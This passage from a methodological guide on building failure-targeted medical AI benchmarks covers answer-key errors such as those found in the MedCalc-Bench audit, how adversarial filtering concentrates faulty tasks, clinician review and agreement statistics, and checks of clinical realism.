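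In 59 of these 72 studies, the drafting model received only a prompt, without a textbook, a guideline or earlier cases. Only six studies showed the model examples of what to write. Zhu and colleagues found examples of both good and bad questions essential, because their drafting models mostly produced flawed questions without them. The studies also relied largely on older models, and only two used the GPT-5 family. Newer models may therefore make fewer of these mistakes, but test-makers still have to look for them.

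### Choosing models and keeping records

Using several drafting models reduces the influence of any one model's habits. Limiting each model's share also helps, because far more drafts pass the filter when the responder is weaker, and those drafts would otherwise dominate the set. Zhu and colleagues' selection program takes a fixed number of drafts from each model and spreads them across the types of false belief.

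The benchmark should not compare models that helped draft or filter its tasks. Older models are well suited to this work, since few people will want to know their scores. If a tested model did take part, the test-maker can leave out the tasks chosen because that model failed them and score it on the rest. Scoring each drafting model's tasks separately would also show whether a result depends on which model wrote them.

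Near-duplicates should go before clinicians spend time on them. Suppose that a set contains 30 questions, three from each of ten myths, and that models' results on questions from the same myth have a correlation of 0.8. The set then carries about as much information as

30 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.8) = 11.5

independent questions. A program can flag similar questions with the method that ProbeLLM uses to group failures. It will miss questions that describe different patients but test the same belief, so a simpler rule is to keep only one question per myth. Control and trap cases need an exemption, because they are near-duplicates by design.

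Finally, each task needs a record of where it came from. The public dataset of *Cancer-Myth* lists the drafting model, the type of cancer, the original myth and its source beside every question. If a treatment guideline changes, a test-maker can find all the questions that rest on the old advice. The record should include the exact version of the model, the date and the full prompt for each draft, not just the template, because in a loop like this one the examples in the prompt change during the run. It should also include the rejected drafts and the reviewers' reasons, because those drafts can serve as control cases and as new examples of what the drafting model should avoid.

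## Making and checking the answer key

An error in the answer key can make a correct response look like a weakness. This is a bigger problem for failure-targeted benchmarks than for ordinary ones, because adversarial filtering tends to keep faulty tasks, such as the Cancer-Myth question about eye surgery.

### Four ways to obtain an answer

| Source of the answer | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
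| Computed from the record | A patient's average glucose in ART | One programming error spoils every answer of that kind |
| Applied from a written rule | Kidney injury after a CT scan in CliniCARE-Bench | The rule does not cover every patient |
| Extracted by a language model | The creatinine level in a MedCalc-Bench patient note | The model picks the wrong value |
| Judged by a clinician | Whether a Cancer-Myth question contains a false belief | Another clinician would disagree |

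Computed answers are the easiest to check because anyone can rerun the program, but the program itself also needs checking. Krohn-Grimberghe compared the code behind MedCalc-Bench's 55 calculators with the published formulas and fixed more than 20 errors. In the Charlson index, which scores a patient's other illnesses, the typo "liver_diease" meant that patients with liver disease got no points for it. A similar mismatch of names in APACHE II, a severity score for intensive care, accounted for 10 of the 19 failures that Krohn-Grimberghe traced to the answer key or the grading. Testing each calculator on a few patients with hand-worked answers, including at least one patient for every item in the score, would have exposed both errors.

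Many answer keys combine several sources. In MedCalc-Bench, a language model extracted the values and a program did the arithmetic, so a mistake by either made the answer wrong. If a health record stores a result in its own field, a program can read it directly, and the test-maker can reserve models and clinicians for information that appears only in free text.

### What a threshold task has to state

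Normal limits vary for chloride as well as magnesium. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reproduces two patient notes with different normal ranges for chloride. The range is 95–112 mmol/L in one and 98–107 in the other, so a level of 110 is normal in the first and high in the second.

Other missing details can reverse an answer. The age and sex rows below use the Cockcroft–Gault estimate of kidney function for a 48 kg patient with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. They also apply an invented rule that reduces a drug dose when the estimate is below 25 mL/min.

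| Missing detail | Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the range | Is a chloride of 110 mmol/L high? | No, if the limit is 112 | Yes, if the limit is 107 |
| Unit | Is a glucose of 20 low? | Yes, dangerously low in mg/dL | No, very high in mmol/L |
| Age | Should a man get the reduced dose? | No at 87 (25.2 mL/min) | Yes at 90 (23.8 mL/min) |
| Sex | Should an 87-year-old get the reduced dose? | No for a man (25.2 mL/min) | Yes for a woman (21.5 mL/min) |
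| Guideline version | What is 70 mg of methadone a day in morphine equivalents? | 840 mg under the older US rule | 329 mg under the current one |

The methadone figures differ because the older rule from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention multiplies daily doses above 60 mg by 12, while the current one multiplies by 4.7. Ye and colleagues point out that guidance from Maryland and Utah still used the older rule in 2025, so a model could follow an official document and fail the task.

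The patient's age and sex can come from the record, but the rule belongs in the instruction. An instruction could read, "Under this hospital's 2026 protocol, magnesium is low below 1.7 mg/dL in adults of either sex. If the latest result is low, order the replacement dose." Stating the rule also means the model doesn't have to recall it, which caused many of the failures in the open-book experiment on MedCalc-Bench. Leaving out the unit can cause the kind of confusion found in ART's potassium passage.

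The task should also specify which point in time the calculation is for. Many MedCalc-Bench notes follow a patient over weeks or months, and the physicians in the audit by Ye and colleagues often could not tell whether to calculate a score at admission, at the worst point of the illness or at discharge.

Boundary-value tasks are especially sensitive to small errors in the answer key. In CURB-65, a pneumonia severity score, a patient gets one point if blood urea nitrogen is above 20 mg/dL. Krohn-Grimberghe found that MedCalc-Bench's code used 19 instead. For whole-number results, this changes the score only at 20, the value a boundary test would use.

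### How MedCalc-Bench got wrong answers

The patients in MedCalc-Bench come from published case reports. GPT-3.5 matched each report to a suitable calculator, GPT-4 extracted the values the calculator needed, and Python scripts calculated the answer. According to Ye and colleagues, the benchmark's creators also reviewed the 1,047 test cases by hand. Even so, the audit found three recurring types of error.

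The first is a misread value. One task asks for a man's anion gap, a measure of acid build-up, corrected for the protein albumin. His sodium was 136, his chloride 101 and his bicarbonate 5, so the uncorrected gap is 136 − 101 − 5 = 30 mEq/L, which is very high. The correction adds 2.5 for every g/dL of albumin below 4. GPT-4 apparently mistook his haemoglobin of 17.1 g/dL for albumin, which gives

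30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75

An albumin of 17.1 is physiologically impossible, and the note does not report the patient's real level. A model that declined to answer for this reason would have failed the task.

Faulty scoring rules are another cause. The Glasgow Coma Scale adds up points for a patient's eye, verbal and motor responses, but the benchmark's script counted one value twice, which made the total too high.

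In other cases, the question does not apply to the patient. One task is to correct a woman's sodium level for high blood sugar, although her glucose was only 33 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The script applied the formula anyway and produced 139.392, which is arithmetically correct but clinically meaningless.

### The three-phase audit

Ye and colleagues wanted to check all 1,047 answers without asking physicians to recalculate each one. They used language models to find the most suspicious cases, then gave some of those to physicians.

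1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, examined each original answer along with the values and rules behind it. It did this five times per case. In 279 cases (26.6%), at least four runs found a clinically meaningful error. A physician checked seven of these and agreed with the criticism every time.
2. The same model then recalculated each answer from the patient note and the question alone, again five times. It could search the web and run Python code. The researchers accepted an answer if at least four runs agreed, or if three agreed and another was very close. This produced answers for 887 cases.
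3. Three physicians calculated the answers for 50 cases in which the original and recalculated answers disagreed strongly. Each physician worked without seeing either answer, and only one physician handled each case.

In the second phase, 220 recalculated answers differed from the originals by more than 5%, and the model labeled another 66 cases unanswerable. These 286 cases make up 27.3% of the test set. In the 50 disputed cases, the recalculated answers agreed with the physicians 37 times (74%) and the original answers agreed 10 times (20%). For whole-number scores below 20, a one-point difference counted as agreement.

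Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the original answers are probably wrong or impossible to compute. They say "at least" because the 160 cases without an accepted answer probably contain errors too. But the 27% counts all 286 disagreements as errors, and some of those original answers may be right. If physicians agreed with 20% of them, as they did in the sample, about 229 errors would remain, or 22% of the test set, before counting any among the 160. The true share could be somewhat below or above 27%, but either is far too high for a benchmark that people use to compare models.

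### Effects on scores and training

Errors in the original answer key made models look much worse than they were. On the 887 cases, four leading models tested in February 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones. The corrected answers come mostly from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of that gain may come from models repeating Gemini's mistakes.

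Wrong answers can also make models worse, because developers train on benchmark tasks. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,593 cases. The only difference was that one copy was rewarded for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recalculated ones. Before training, both scored 28% on the 50 cases with physicians' answers. Afterward, the copy trained on the original answers scored 38.4%, and the copy trained on the recalculated answers scored 51.9%.

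The gain was smaller on all 887 cases (8.7 points) and on three other medical test sets (about one point). The 50 cases exaggerate the effect because the researchers chose them for strong disagreement between the two sets of answers. For the same reason, the 74% and 20% agreement rates do not describe the whole benchmark.

Relying on one physician per case is another weakness, because a second physician might reach a different answer. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), pairs of physicians independently marked the faulty steps in the reasoning for 1,000 medical cases. Their agreement was good but far from perfect (Cohen's kappa of 0.69), even though both physicians started from the same suggested labels.

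Running one model five times protects against occasional slips but not against a mistake that the model makes consistently. Adding other models helps only partly. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes 48 attempts at a physics calculation with 16 model set-ups. 27 of the attempts gave the same wrong value, so a majority vote would have put that value in the answer key.

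### Why filtering collects wrong keys

Suppose a drafting model writes 1,000 tasks, and 50 of them have wrong keys. The target model fails 20% of the 950 sound tasks, or 190. If it also appears to fail every task with a wrong key, adversarial filtering keeps

190 + 50 = 240

tasks, and 50 ÷ 240 = 21% of them are faulty. Only 5% of the drafts had wrong keys, but the filter removed most of the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones.

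Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives a general formula for this:

share of faulty tasks after filtering = π × c ÷ f

π is the share of tasks with wrong keys before filtering, c is the share of those tasks that the filter keeps, and f is the share of all tasks that it keeps. The example gives 0.05 × 1 ÷ 0.24 = 21%.

In practice, c is usually below 1, because a target model sometimes makes the same mistake as the key. Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose validation images people have since relabelled. About 11% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% of the labels on images that all 66 image classifiers in the experiment got wrong. Selecting those images caught only about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images, but it included fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

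Medical exam questions seem to show a similar pattern. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 3,076 questions to twelve models, and all twelve missed 107 of them. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer instead of the official one. They then asked a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to examine the answer keys. It judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions (61%), compared with 60 of the 445 questions (13%) on which the four leading models disagreed.

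No clinician confirmed these judgments, and the auditing model may make the same mistakes as the models whose answers it supported. One of the 107 questions asks whether the Barthel index, a measure of everyday independence, is adequate on its own for judging recovery from a stroke. The key is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". Someone would have to read the original study to decide which answer is right.

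Removing all 125 suspect questions did not change the ranking of the twelve models. This is little reassurance for a failure-targeted benchmark, because its main result is a failure rate, which wrong answer keys raise even if the ranking stays the same.

### Stronger models make the problem worse

As the target model improves, it fails fewer sound tasks, but the wrong keys remain. For the same 1,000 drafts, the filter gives these results:

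| Failure rate on sound tasks | Sound tasks kept | Faulty tasks kept | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 10% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 50 | 51% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

If the true failure rate is 5%, about half of the benchmark is faulty, so a perfect model would score 49%. A reader might conclude that the model had a serious weakness.

Requiring repeated failures can have the same effect as using a stronger model. Suppose the 20% failure rate is due to chance, so the target model fails any sound task on one run in five. It would then fail only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the sound tasks three times in a row, and the filter would keep about 8 sound tasks and all 50 faulty ones.

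Physicists have already found this problem in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions whose makers selected questions that leading models could not answer. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts check 98 physics questions from the exam that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. The question or the reference answer was faulty in 86 cases, the grading was wrong in another 4, and only 8 were real errors by the model. After the researchers removed the faulty questions and corrected the grading, the model's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

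In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in the exam. They left 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed the other 689 as uncertain. Some revisions only clarified the wording, so these figures do not mean most answers were wrong. On questions where the original problem or answer was wrong, the eight models they tested scored 30 to 40 points higher on average after the corrections.

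### Finding the wrong keys

The filter is also a good way to find wrong keys, if reviewers check every task it keeps. At a 5% failure rate, they would check about 98 tasks instead of 1,000, and under the assumptions above, those would include all 50 with wrong keys. Checking only a sample would leave many wrong keys in the benchmark. Getting 200 sound tasks at this rate would require a drafting model to write about 4,200 tasks and reviewers to check about 410.

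Reviewers can start with tasks that almost every model fails. Another 2026 paper called *Beyond Accuracy*, this one on statistical reasoning, did this with 73 multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers went back to the original exam materials for every question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong keys, both in the same exam. Most of the other questions they checked were hard for legitimate reasons or depended on an image.

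A program can catch some simpler faults. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* counts a failure against a model only after checking whether its answer would match the reference with a change of sign, order or unit. In medicine, this check would catch a key written in grams when the model answered in milligrams.

If several models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the test-maker should investigate but not simply adopt it, since the models may share a mistake. A clinician should work out the problem without seeing either answer, as the physicians did in the MedCalc-Bench audit.

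### When the right answer is "cannot be determined"

The anion gap task has no numerical answer because the patient's albumin level is missing, but MedCalc-Bench still required one. Its answer key therefore fails a careful model and passes one that repeats GPT-4's mistake. Filtering would probably keep the task, so the benchmark would penalise the caution that a hospital would want.

Ye and colleagues recalculated 887 answers, of which 66 (7.4%) were "N/A", meaning the score could not be computed or did not suit the patient. They recommend keeping such tasks and correcting the key to "N/A". *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) creates unanswerable tasks on purpose by removing important context from medical multiple-choice questions and adding an option to abstain.

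Every task should allow the answer "unknown", including tasks that provide enough information. If only the unanswerable tasks offered this option, its presence would reveal the correct answer. The instruction also has to specify when to use it. Ye and colleagues told their models to answer "unknown" only if key information was clearly missing and they could not reasonably infer it.

A missing value does not always make a question unanswerable. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can tell when incomplete information is still enough, using scores such as CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two for a previous stroke. Suppose the task is to decide whether the score is at least 2, and the record does not show whether a 70-year-old patient has diabetes.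 None of these invented patients has had a stroke:

| Heart failure | High blood pressure | Possible scores | Is the score at least 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 or 3 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 1 or 2 | Cannot be determined |
| No | No | 0 or 1 | No |

A model that abstains whenever a fact is missing will get only the middle patient right, while one that treats a missing diabetes status as "no diabetes" will get only the other two right. The test-maker can find the correct answer by trying every possible value of the missing fact and checking whether the conclusion changes.

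"Cannot be determined" should be the correct answer only when the patient's information is insufficient to answer the question, not when reviewers could not agree on an answer. Zhai and colleagues put disputed questions in a separate group and recorded what kind of expert might resolve them.

For an agent, the key should also specify what to do next. In the case with the missing albumin, the agent might order an albumin test if its instructions allow that, or report what is missing and leave the record unchanged. For the patient with low blood sugar, the agent should explain that the sodium correction does not apply, and ordering more tests would not change that.

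## Clinician review

A program can confirm that a potassium result is in a patient's record, but it cannot judge whether a doctor would treat that patient. Test-makers therefore ask doctors or other health professionals to check the tasks and answers. They have to decide which specialists to ask, how many should see each task, and whether to review every task or a sample. They also have to choose the questions, decide whether reviewers see the proposed answer, and settle disagreements. Five benchmarks show how much these choices vary:

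| Benchmark | Reviewers | Tasks reviewed | What they judged | Saw the proposed answer? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Clinical experts, number not given | A subset, size not given | Relevance and logic | Not stated | None |
| MedEinst | Four physicians | 1,500 of 5,383 pairs | Seven yes-or-no questions | Yes | 96.1% valid |
| Cancer-Myth | Oncologists, number per question not given | All 888 candidates | Whether the false belief is present and the correction sound | Yes | 585 accepted |
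| mARC-QA | Three physicians, by majority | All 100 | Whether a medical graduate could reasonably answer | Not stated | Five physicians later averaged 66% on the test |
| PhysicianBench | 11 physicians, number per task not given | All 100 | Clarity, reasoning, completeness, safety and match with the record | Yes | At least two rounds per task on average |

### How PhysicianBench reviewed its tasks

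PhysicianBench has the most developed process of the five. Its tasks began as electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary-care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and replies with advice. Liu and colleagues collected 185 cases and kept only those that involved at least two steps of reasoning and several kinds of data. The finished benchmark has 100 tasks from 21 specialties.

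To protect patients' privacy, the researchers shifted dates in the records, added random noise to test results, removed some diagnoses and medicines, inserted irrelevant ones, and had a language model rewrite the notes. They tried to preserve the clinical meaning, but changes like these can invalidate a task. If noise moves a potassium level from 3.4 to 3.6, for example, a rule to replace potassium below 3.5 no longer applies. The reviewers therefore had to check each answer against both the altered record and the specialist's advice.

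The process has four steps:

1. A language model helps draft the instruction, a summary of the correct solution and the grading criteria.
2. A physician works through a checklist with the patient's record at hand. Each item has set responses, such as "clear", "ambiguous" or "missing context", and the physician must explain any negative one.
3. A language model turns the physician's comments into edits. For each edit, it records the old text, the new text, the comment behind the change and a reason. If a change to the instruction also affects the grading, it drafts a matching edit there.
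4. A physician approves or rejects each edit separately. A rejection sends the task back to step 3, and the task enters the benchmark only when a physician has approved every change.

A review session took about 20 minutes, and tasks needed at least two rounds on average. If every round took a full session, the 100 tasks required at least 4,000 minutes (100 × 2 × 20), which is about 67 hours in total, or about six hours per physician.

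Physicians approve each edit individually, so they stay in control of what the model changes. But the approval screen focuses on the changes, so a fault the first reviewer missed could easily remain. Liu and colleagues do not report how often reviewers disagreed, or how many of the 85 discarded cases failed the review rather than the initial selection.

### What the agents got wrong

PhysicianBench divides its tasks into 670 checkpoints, such as finding a laboratory result, choosing a dose or placing an order. An agent must pass every checkpoint in a task to complete it. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, with 31.7% and 18%.

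These results describe models from the first half of 2026. In June, the PhysicianBench leaderboard still had GPT-5.5 in first place and listed no newer models. A later version of the abstract covers 13 models instead of 12, but the best score is unchanged. HealthRex, the Stanford group behind the benchmark, has since released *SimEHR*, a simulated record system that agents operate by screen, mouse and keyboard, and has announced a version of PhysicianBench for it.

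*TeleMedBench* (2026), published in November, tests agents on complete online consultations. No model set-up passed more than 25% of them. Models that made good clinical decisions still failed most consultations because they told patients something inaccurate, used tools incorrectly or left the documentation incomplete.

The PhysicianBench researchers sorted the failed checkpoints by the ability each one tests:

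| Type of checkpoint | Share of failures, average of 12 models | Share of failures, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 50.4% | 42.5% |
| Carrying out actions | 18.8% | 19.4% |
| Documentation | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Data retrieval | 12.4% | 10.0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that clinical reasoning is the main bottleneck. However, the table shows shares of all failures, not how often agents failed each type of checkpoint. In a sample task on the project's website, three of the six checkpoints test reasoning. If the whole benchmark had that mix, an agent equally likely to fail every checkpoint would also have half its failures in reasoning.

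In a closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, outright wrong conclusions were rare. Most reasoning failures were incomplete answers or near misses, in which the agent left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When an agent failed to act, it had usually described the right order in its note but never placed it.

The sample task shows one of the rare wrong conclusions. The patient had secondary adrenal insufficiency, a hormone deficiency caused in this case by long-term steroid eye drops and opioids. Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed the primary form instead, based on a high level of the hormone renin. It recommended fludrocortisone, a drug that patients with the secondary form do not need and that can raise blood pressure. It also wrote that the patient needed an urgent cardiology referral, but did not order one.

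Because most failures are omissions, the score depends heavily on whether each required item is necessary. If 13 of the 670 checkpoints wrongly failed good work, each in a different task, no agent could complete more than 87% of the benchmark. Reviewers of long tasks therefore have to check the grading criteria as carefully as the final answer.

### Choosing the reviewers

The right specialty for a reviewer depends on the weakness being tested. A hospital doctor or pharmacist can judge a potassium order, but a question about whether a patient with colorectal cancer needs a permanent colostomy bag requires someone who treats that disease.

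Eight of PhysicianBench's 11 reviewers work in internal medicine, and the other three in cardiology, emergency medicine and psychiatry. None lists endocrinology, haematology, gastroenterology or infectious disease as a department, although 36 of the 100 tasks are in those fields. Liu and colleagues point out that a specialist had already answered each original question, so the reviewers only had to verify that the task was faithful to that answer and still made sense.

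This is a reasonable way to save specialists' time, but the checkpoints can contain new judgements. In the adrenal task, the patient takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day, within the usual range of 15–25 mg stated in the task, but one checkpoint requires the agent to attribute the symptoms to too low a dose. An endocrinologist can judge better than a general internist whether another explanation would be acceptable. A test-maker could have generalists review everything and send specialists only the judgements that depend on their field.

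The number of reviewers matters less than the rule for combining their opinions. Suppose each reviewer overlooks 30% of faulty tasks and wrongly objects to 5% of sound ones, independently of the others:

| Rule | Faulty tasks that pass unchallenged | Sound tasks challenged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 5% |
| Three reviewers, and a majority must object | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| Three reviewers, and any objection leads to discussion | 2.7% | 14.3% |

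Under majority voting, one reviewer who spots a real fault can be outvoted by two who missed it, so tripling the review work improves detection only slightly. Discussing every objection is better. The true gain will be smaller than in the table, because reviewers tend to overlook the same subtle faults.

### Reviewing every task or a sample

If reviewers check 60 randomly chosen tasks and find no faults, the benchmark may still contain many. To find the highest fault rate that is reasonably compatible with this result, call the rate p and ask when a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

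(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

This gives p = 4.9%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of tasks reviewed.

| Tasks reviewed, with no faults found | Highest plausible fault rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

In a benchmark of 600 tasks, a fault rate of 4.9% would mean about 29 faulty tasks. The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every fault in the tasks they check and that the test-maker chose the sample at random, so it does not apply to a "representative" sample picked by hand.

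Even a large random sample can miss a rare type of task. Suppose six of the 600 tasks are about magnesium in patients on dialysis, and all six have the wrong limit. A random sample of 60 has a 53% chance of containing none of them. The overall fault rate might be only 1%, but every result about dialysis patients would be wrong.

Sampling separately from each type of task reduces this risk. For MedEinst, Chen, Zhu and colleagues similarly used a stratified sample, dividing the pairs into groups and sampling from each. They revised 2.1% of the sampled pairs and excluded another 1.8%. When tasks share a template, a clinician should review the full template and then check a few patients, including unusual ones.

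Reviewing every task is usually worthwhile for a failure-targeted benchmark of a few hundred tasks. At five minutes each, 600 short tasks take 50 hours to review. Reviewing only a sample is particularly risky after adversarial filtering, which raises the share of faulty tasks. A random sample is more useful for an early draft, when the aim is to learn what kinds of faults the drafting model introduces.

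### A checklist with four parts

A single question such as "Is this task valid?" is hard to interpret, because a task can be sound in one respect and faulty in another. In ART's magnesium task, the value of 1.8 matches the record, but the instruction does not state the limit for treatment. mARC-QA's patient without a brain tests a definite weakness but is very unlikely to appear in a hospital. The following checklist keeps these judgements separate:

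| Part | Questions for the reviewer | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Factual key | Do the values, dates and units match the record? Does the calculation give the stated result? | Correct the key and check other tasks made by the same program |
| Clinical rule | Does the task state the rule it relies on? Does the rule apply to this patient? Would following it be safe? | State or replace the rule, or add the missing patient details |
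| Intended weakness | Does the decisive fact really change the correct answer? Is the answer to the control case also correct? Is every item required for a pass necessary? | Rewrite the trap, or keep the task only as a control |
| Realism | Could a clinician receive this request with this information? Could the illness, treatment and timing occur together? | Repair the details, or label the task as an artificial stress test |

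Each question needs three possible responses: "yes", "no" and "cannot tell". Without the third, a reviewer who lacks the relevant expertise has to guess. Reviewers should briefly explain every "no" or "cannot tell", as in PhysicianBench, so that the person revising the task knows what to change.

The reasons for rejection in Cancer-Myth show why reviewers need separate questions about the intended weakness. In the question about eye surgery, the correction was true, but the patient had no mistaken belief to correct. Zhu and colleagues also describe drafts that had a problem with the clinical rule, because the correction recommended surgery without knowing the patient's age, which can affect whether surgery is suitable.

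A reviewer can confirm that a trap is logically sound, but showing that it triggers the weakness in a model requires an experiment with control cases. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their expert review did not establish that their traps trigger the weakness.

### Solving the task before seeing the answer

PhysicianBench's reviewers read the proposed solution and decided whether it was right. This is fast, but it encourages anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Reviewers are more likely to accept a plausible error they read than to make the same error themselves. In a blind review, the clinician solves the task before seeing the answer key.

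None of the five benchmarks compared the two methods on the same tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. mARC-QA gives a partial comparison. At least two of three physicians approved each question as reasonable for a medical graduate, but when five physicians took the test, most of them missed the official answer to 20 of the 100 questions. However, the first group was asked about difficulty, so they may not have checked the answers closely.

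MedCalc-Bench is more worrying. Its creators reviewed the answers by hand, but physicians later found many wrong answers by calculating the results without seeing the original answers.

Clinicians do not accept everything they read. The oncologists who reviewed Cancer-Myth rejected a third of the questions even though they saw the proposed corrections.

*KnowBench* (2026) reports that clinicians kept between 96.8% and 98.9% of the text in AI-written notes, depending on their specialty. The notes may have been excellent, or clinicians may have overlooked mistakes. A high retention rate doesn't show which explanation is right, because errors that clinicians miss also count as kept text.

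Solving a full PhysicianBench case blind might take a specialist far longer than 20 minutes. A practical compromise is to hide only the answer to the decisive step. For a threshold task, the reviewer would read the record, write down whether to order the drug, and then see the key and complete the checklist. For a trap case, the reviewer would commit to a diagnosis before learning which fact the test-maker had changed.

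If the blind answer differs from the key, either could be wrong, so another reviewer should check the task. *HealthBench Professional*, an OpenAI benchmark based on doctors' conversations with ChatGPT, uses scoring guides that three or more reviewers discussed and revised. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, doctors' answers scored 43.7 on this benchmark, even though the doctors had unlimited time and internet access. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians. OpenAI was testing its own product with its own benchmark, but the result still suggests that one doctor's answer shouldn't be treated as final.

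Test-makers can also measure anchoring by adding some tasks with deliberately wrong answer keys to each batch. If reviewers approve four out of ten of these, their approval of the remaining tasks is weak evidence that those keys are correct. Test-makers should tell reviewers beforehand that some answers are wrong, without saying which, and remove the deliberately wrong tasks before releasing the benchmark.

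### Measuring agreement and settling disputes

When several people review the same tasks, test-makers often report Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much more the reviewers agree than they would by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of reviewer pairs that gave the same verdict on a task, averaged over the tasks. Chance agreement depends on how often the reviewers used each verdict overall. The scale is the same as for Cohen's kappa, which compares only two reviewers.

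Suppose three reviewers each judge ten tasks. In both of the following cases, they give 26 verdicts of "sound" and 4 of "faulty":

| How the four "faulty" verdicts fall | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three on one task and one on another | 93.3% | 76.9% | 0.71 |
| One on each of four tasks | 73.3% | 76.9% | −0.15 |

In the second case, pairs of reviewers agree 73% of the time, but no two reviewers ever identify the same faulty task. Their agreement comes from calling most tasks sound. Kappa reveals this, but a few verdicts can change it greatly when faults are rare, so a test-maker should publish the counts alongside it.

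Reviewers can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Three doctors who learned the same outdated rule will agree with one another, and showing them all the same proposed answer may increase their agreement. MedEinst's kappa of 0.79 therefore shows only that its physicians applied the seven questions consistently.

mARC-QA offers a way to find tasks where a shared mistake is possible. On the 20 questions that most physicians missed, their average accuracy was 36%, compared with 73% on the others. The physicians and DeepSeek-R1 both clearly missed eight of the 20. Kim and colleagues inspected these eight and found no systematic flaws. An outside specialist who had not written the questions would provide a stronger check.

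How to settle a dispute depends on its cause. If one reviewer overlooked a result in the record, pointing it out should be enough. If two hospitals use different limits, the test-maker can add one hospital's rule to the instruction. But if competent doctors would still choose different treatments given all the facts and rules, the task has no single correct answer. The test-maker should then accept both treatments or drop the task, because a majority vote would count a reasonable choice as a model failure.

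### Letting models approve tasks

Mantravadi and colleagues plan to have the medical models MedGemma and Med-PaLM approve most ART tasks and pass only the doubtful ones to experts. The plan is appealing because language models can check tasks much faster than doctors can.

MedEinst provides some evidence that automated review can work as a first filter, since physicians found faults in only about 4–6% of the sampled pairs that its three language models had passed. The models still missed some faulty pairs, and this rate does not show how many they caught.

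The main objection is that the checking model may share the drafting model's errors. Suppose 30 of 600 tasks are faulty. A checker that flags 80% of the faulty tasks as uncertain would send 24 to experts and approve 6. But if half of the 30 faults come from a misconception both models share, the checker would confidently approve those 15, plus 3 of the other 15, so 18 faulty tasks would enter the benchmark instead of 6.

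This risk is greater for failure-targeted tasks, because they are designed to expose mistakes that language models make. A checker model that associates blood thinners with bleeding in the brain might approve an answer key that calls for a CT scan for mARC-QA's patient without a brain, or reject the correct key. Using a checker from another company helps only if that model does not have the same weakness.

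Confidence scores are a poor safeguard against shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues asked models each mARC-QA question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and took repeated answers as a sign of confidence. Even the best models were more confident than their accuracy justified, and smaller models were worse. Medical training did not guarantee better judgement, since MedAlpaca and two Meditron models scored close to zero. These are older models, and the best general models now do much better on this test, but test-makers still need to measure how well their own checker works.

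In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians and nine language models rated the same answers to medical questions with the same scoring guide. The researchers then examined how well the models matched the physicians, whether the models were biased and when they declined to judge. The study was about grading answers, but a test-maker could use the same design to see whether a model can review tasks.

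Until a model has passed such a test, it is safer to use it to find problems than to approve tasks. It can compare values with the record, flag missing units and list possible objections for a clinician to consider. If it does approve tasks, clinicians should still review a random sample of its high-confidence approvals, since checking only the doubtful ones would miss its confident mistakes. A good trial would mix the 303 questions that oncologists rejected from Cancer-Myth with the 585 they accepted. A checker that approves most of the rejected questions is not ready to replace a clinician.

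## Checking tasks against real practice

A task can have a correct answer that every reviewer accepts and still describe a situation that no doctor will ever meet. Clinical plausibility means that a task could arise in ordinary clinical work in the form in which it is put. Four parts of a task can be unrealistic, and each needs a different repair:

| Part | Correct but unrealistic task | Possible repair |
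|---|---|---|
| Patient | A patient born without a brain takes a blood thinner, and the agent must not order a brain scan | A patient has pain that suggests an inflamed gallbladder, but surgeons removed the gallbladder years ago |
| Record | The patient's chart contains one potassium result and nothing else | Place the result in a full chart, among hundreds of others |
| Request | The agent must choose which of eight drugs is missing from a prescription list | Ask the agent to compare the hospital's list with the medicines the patient took at home |
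| Workflow | The agent must diagnose chest pain from one message | Let the agent ask questions and order tests before it answers |

The repaired patient still tests whether a model notices a missing organ, but hospitals see people without a gallbladder every day.

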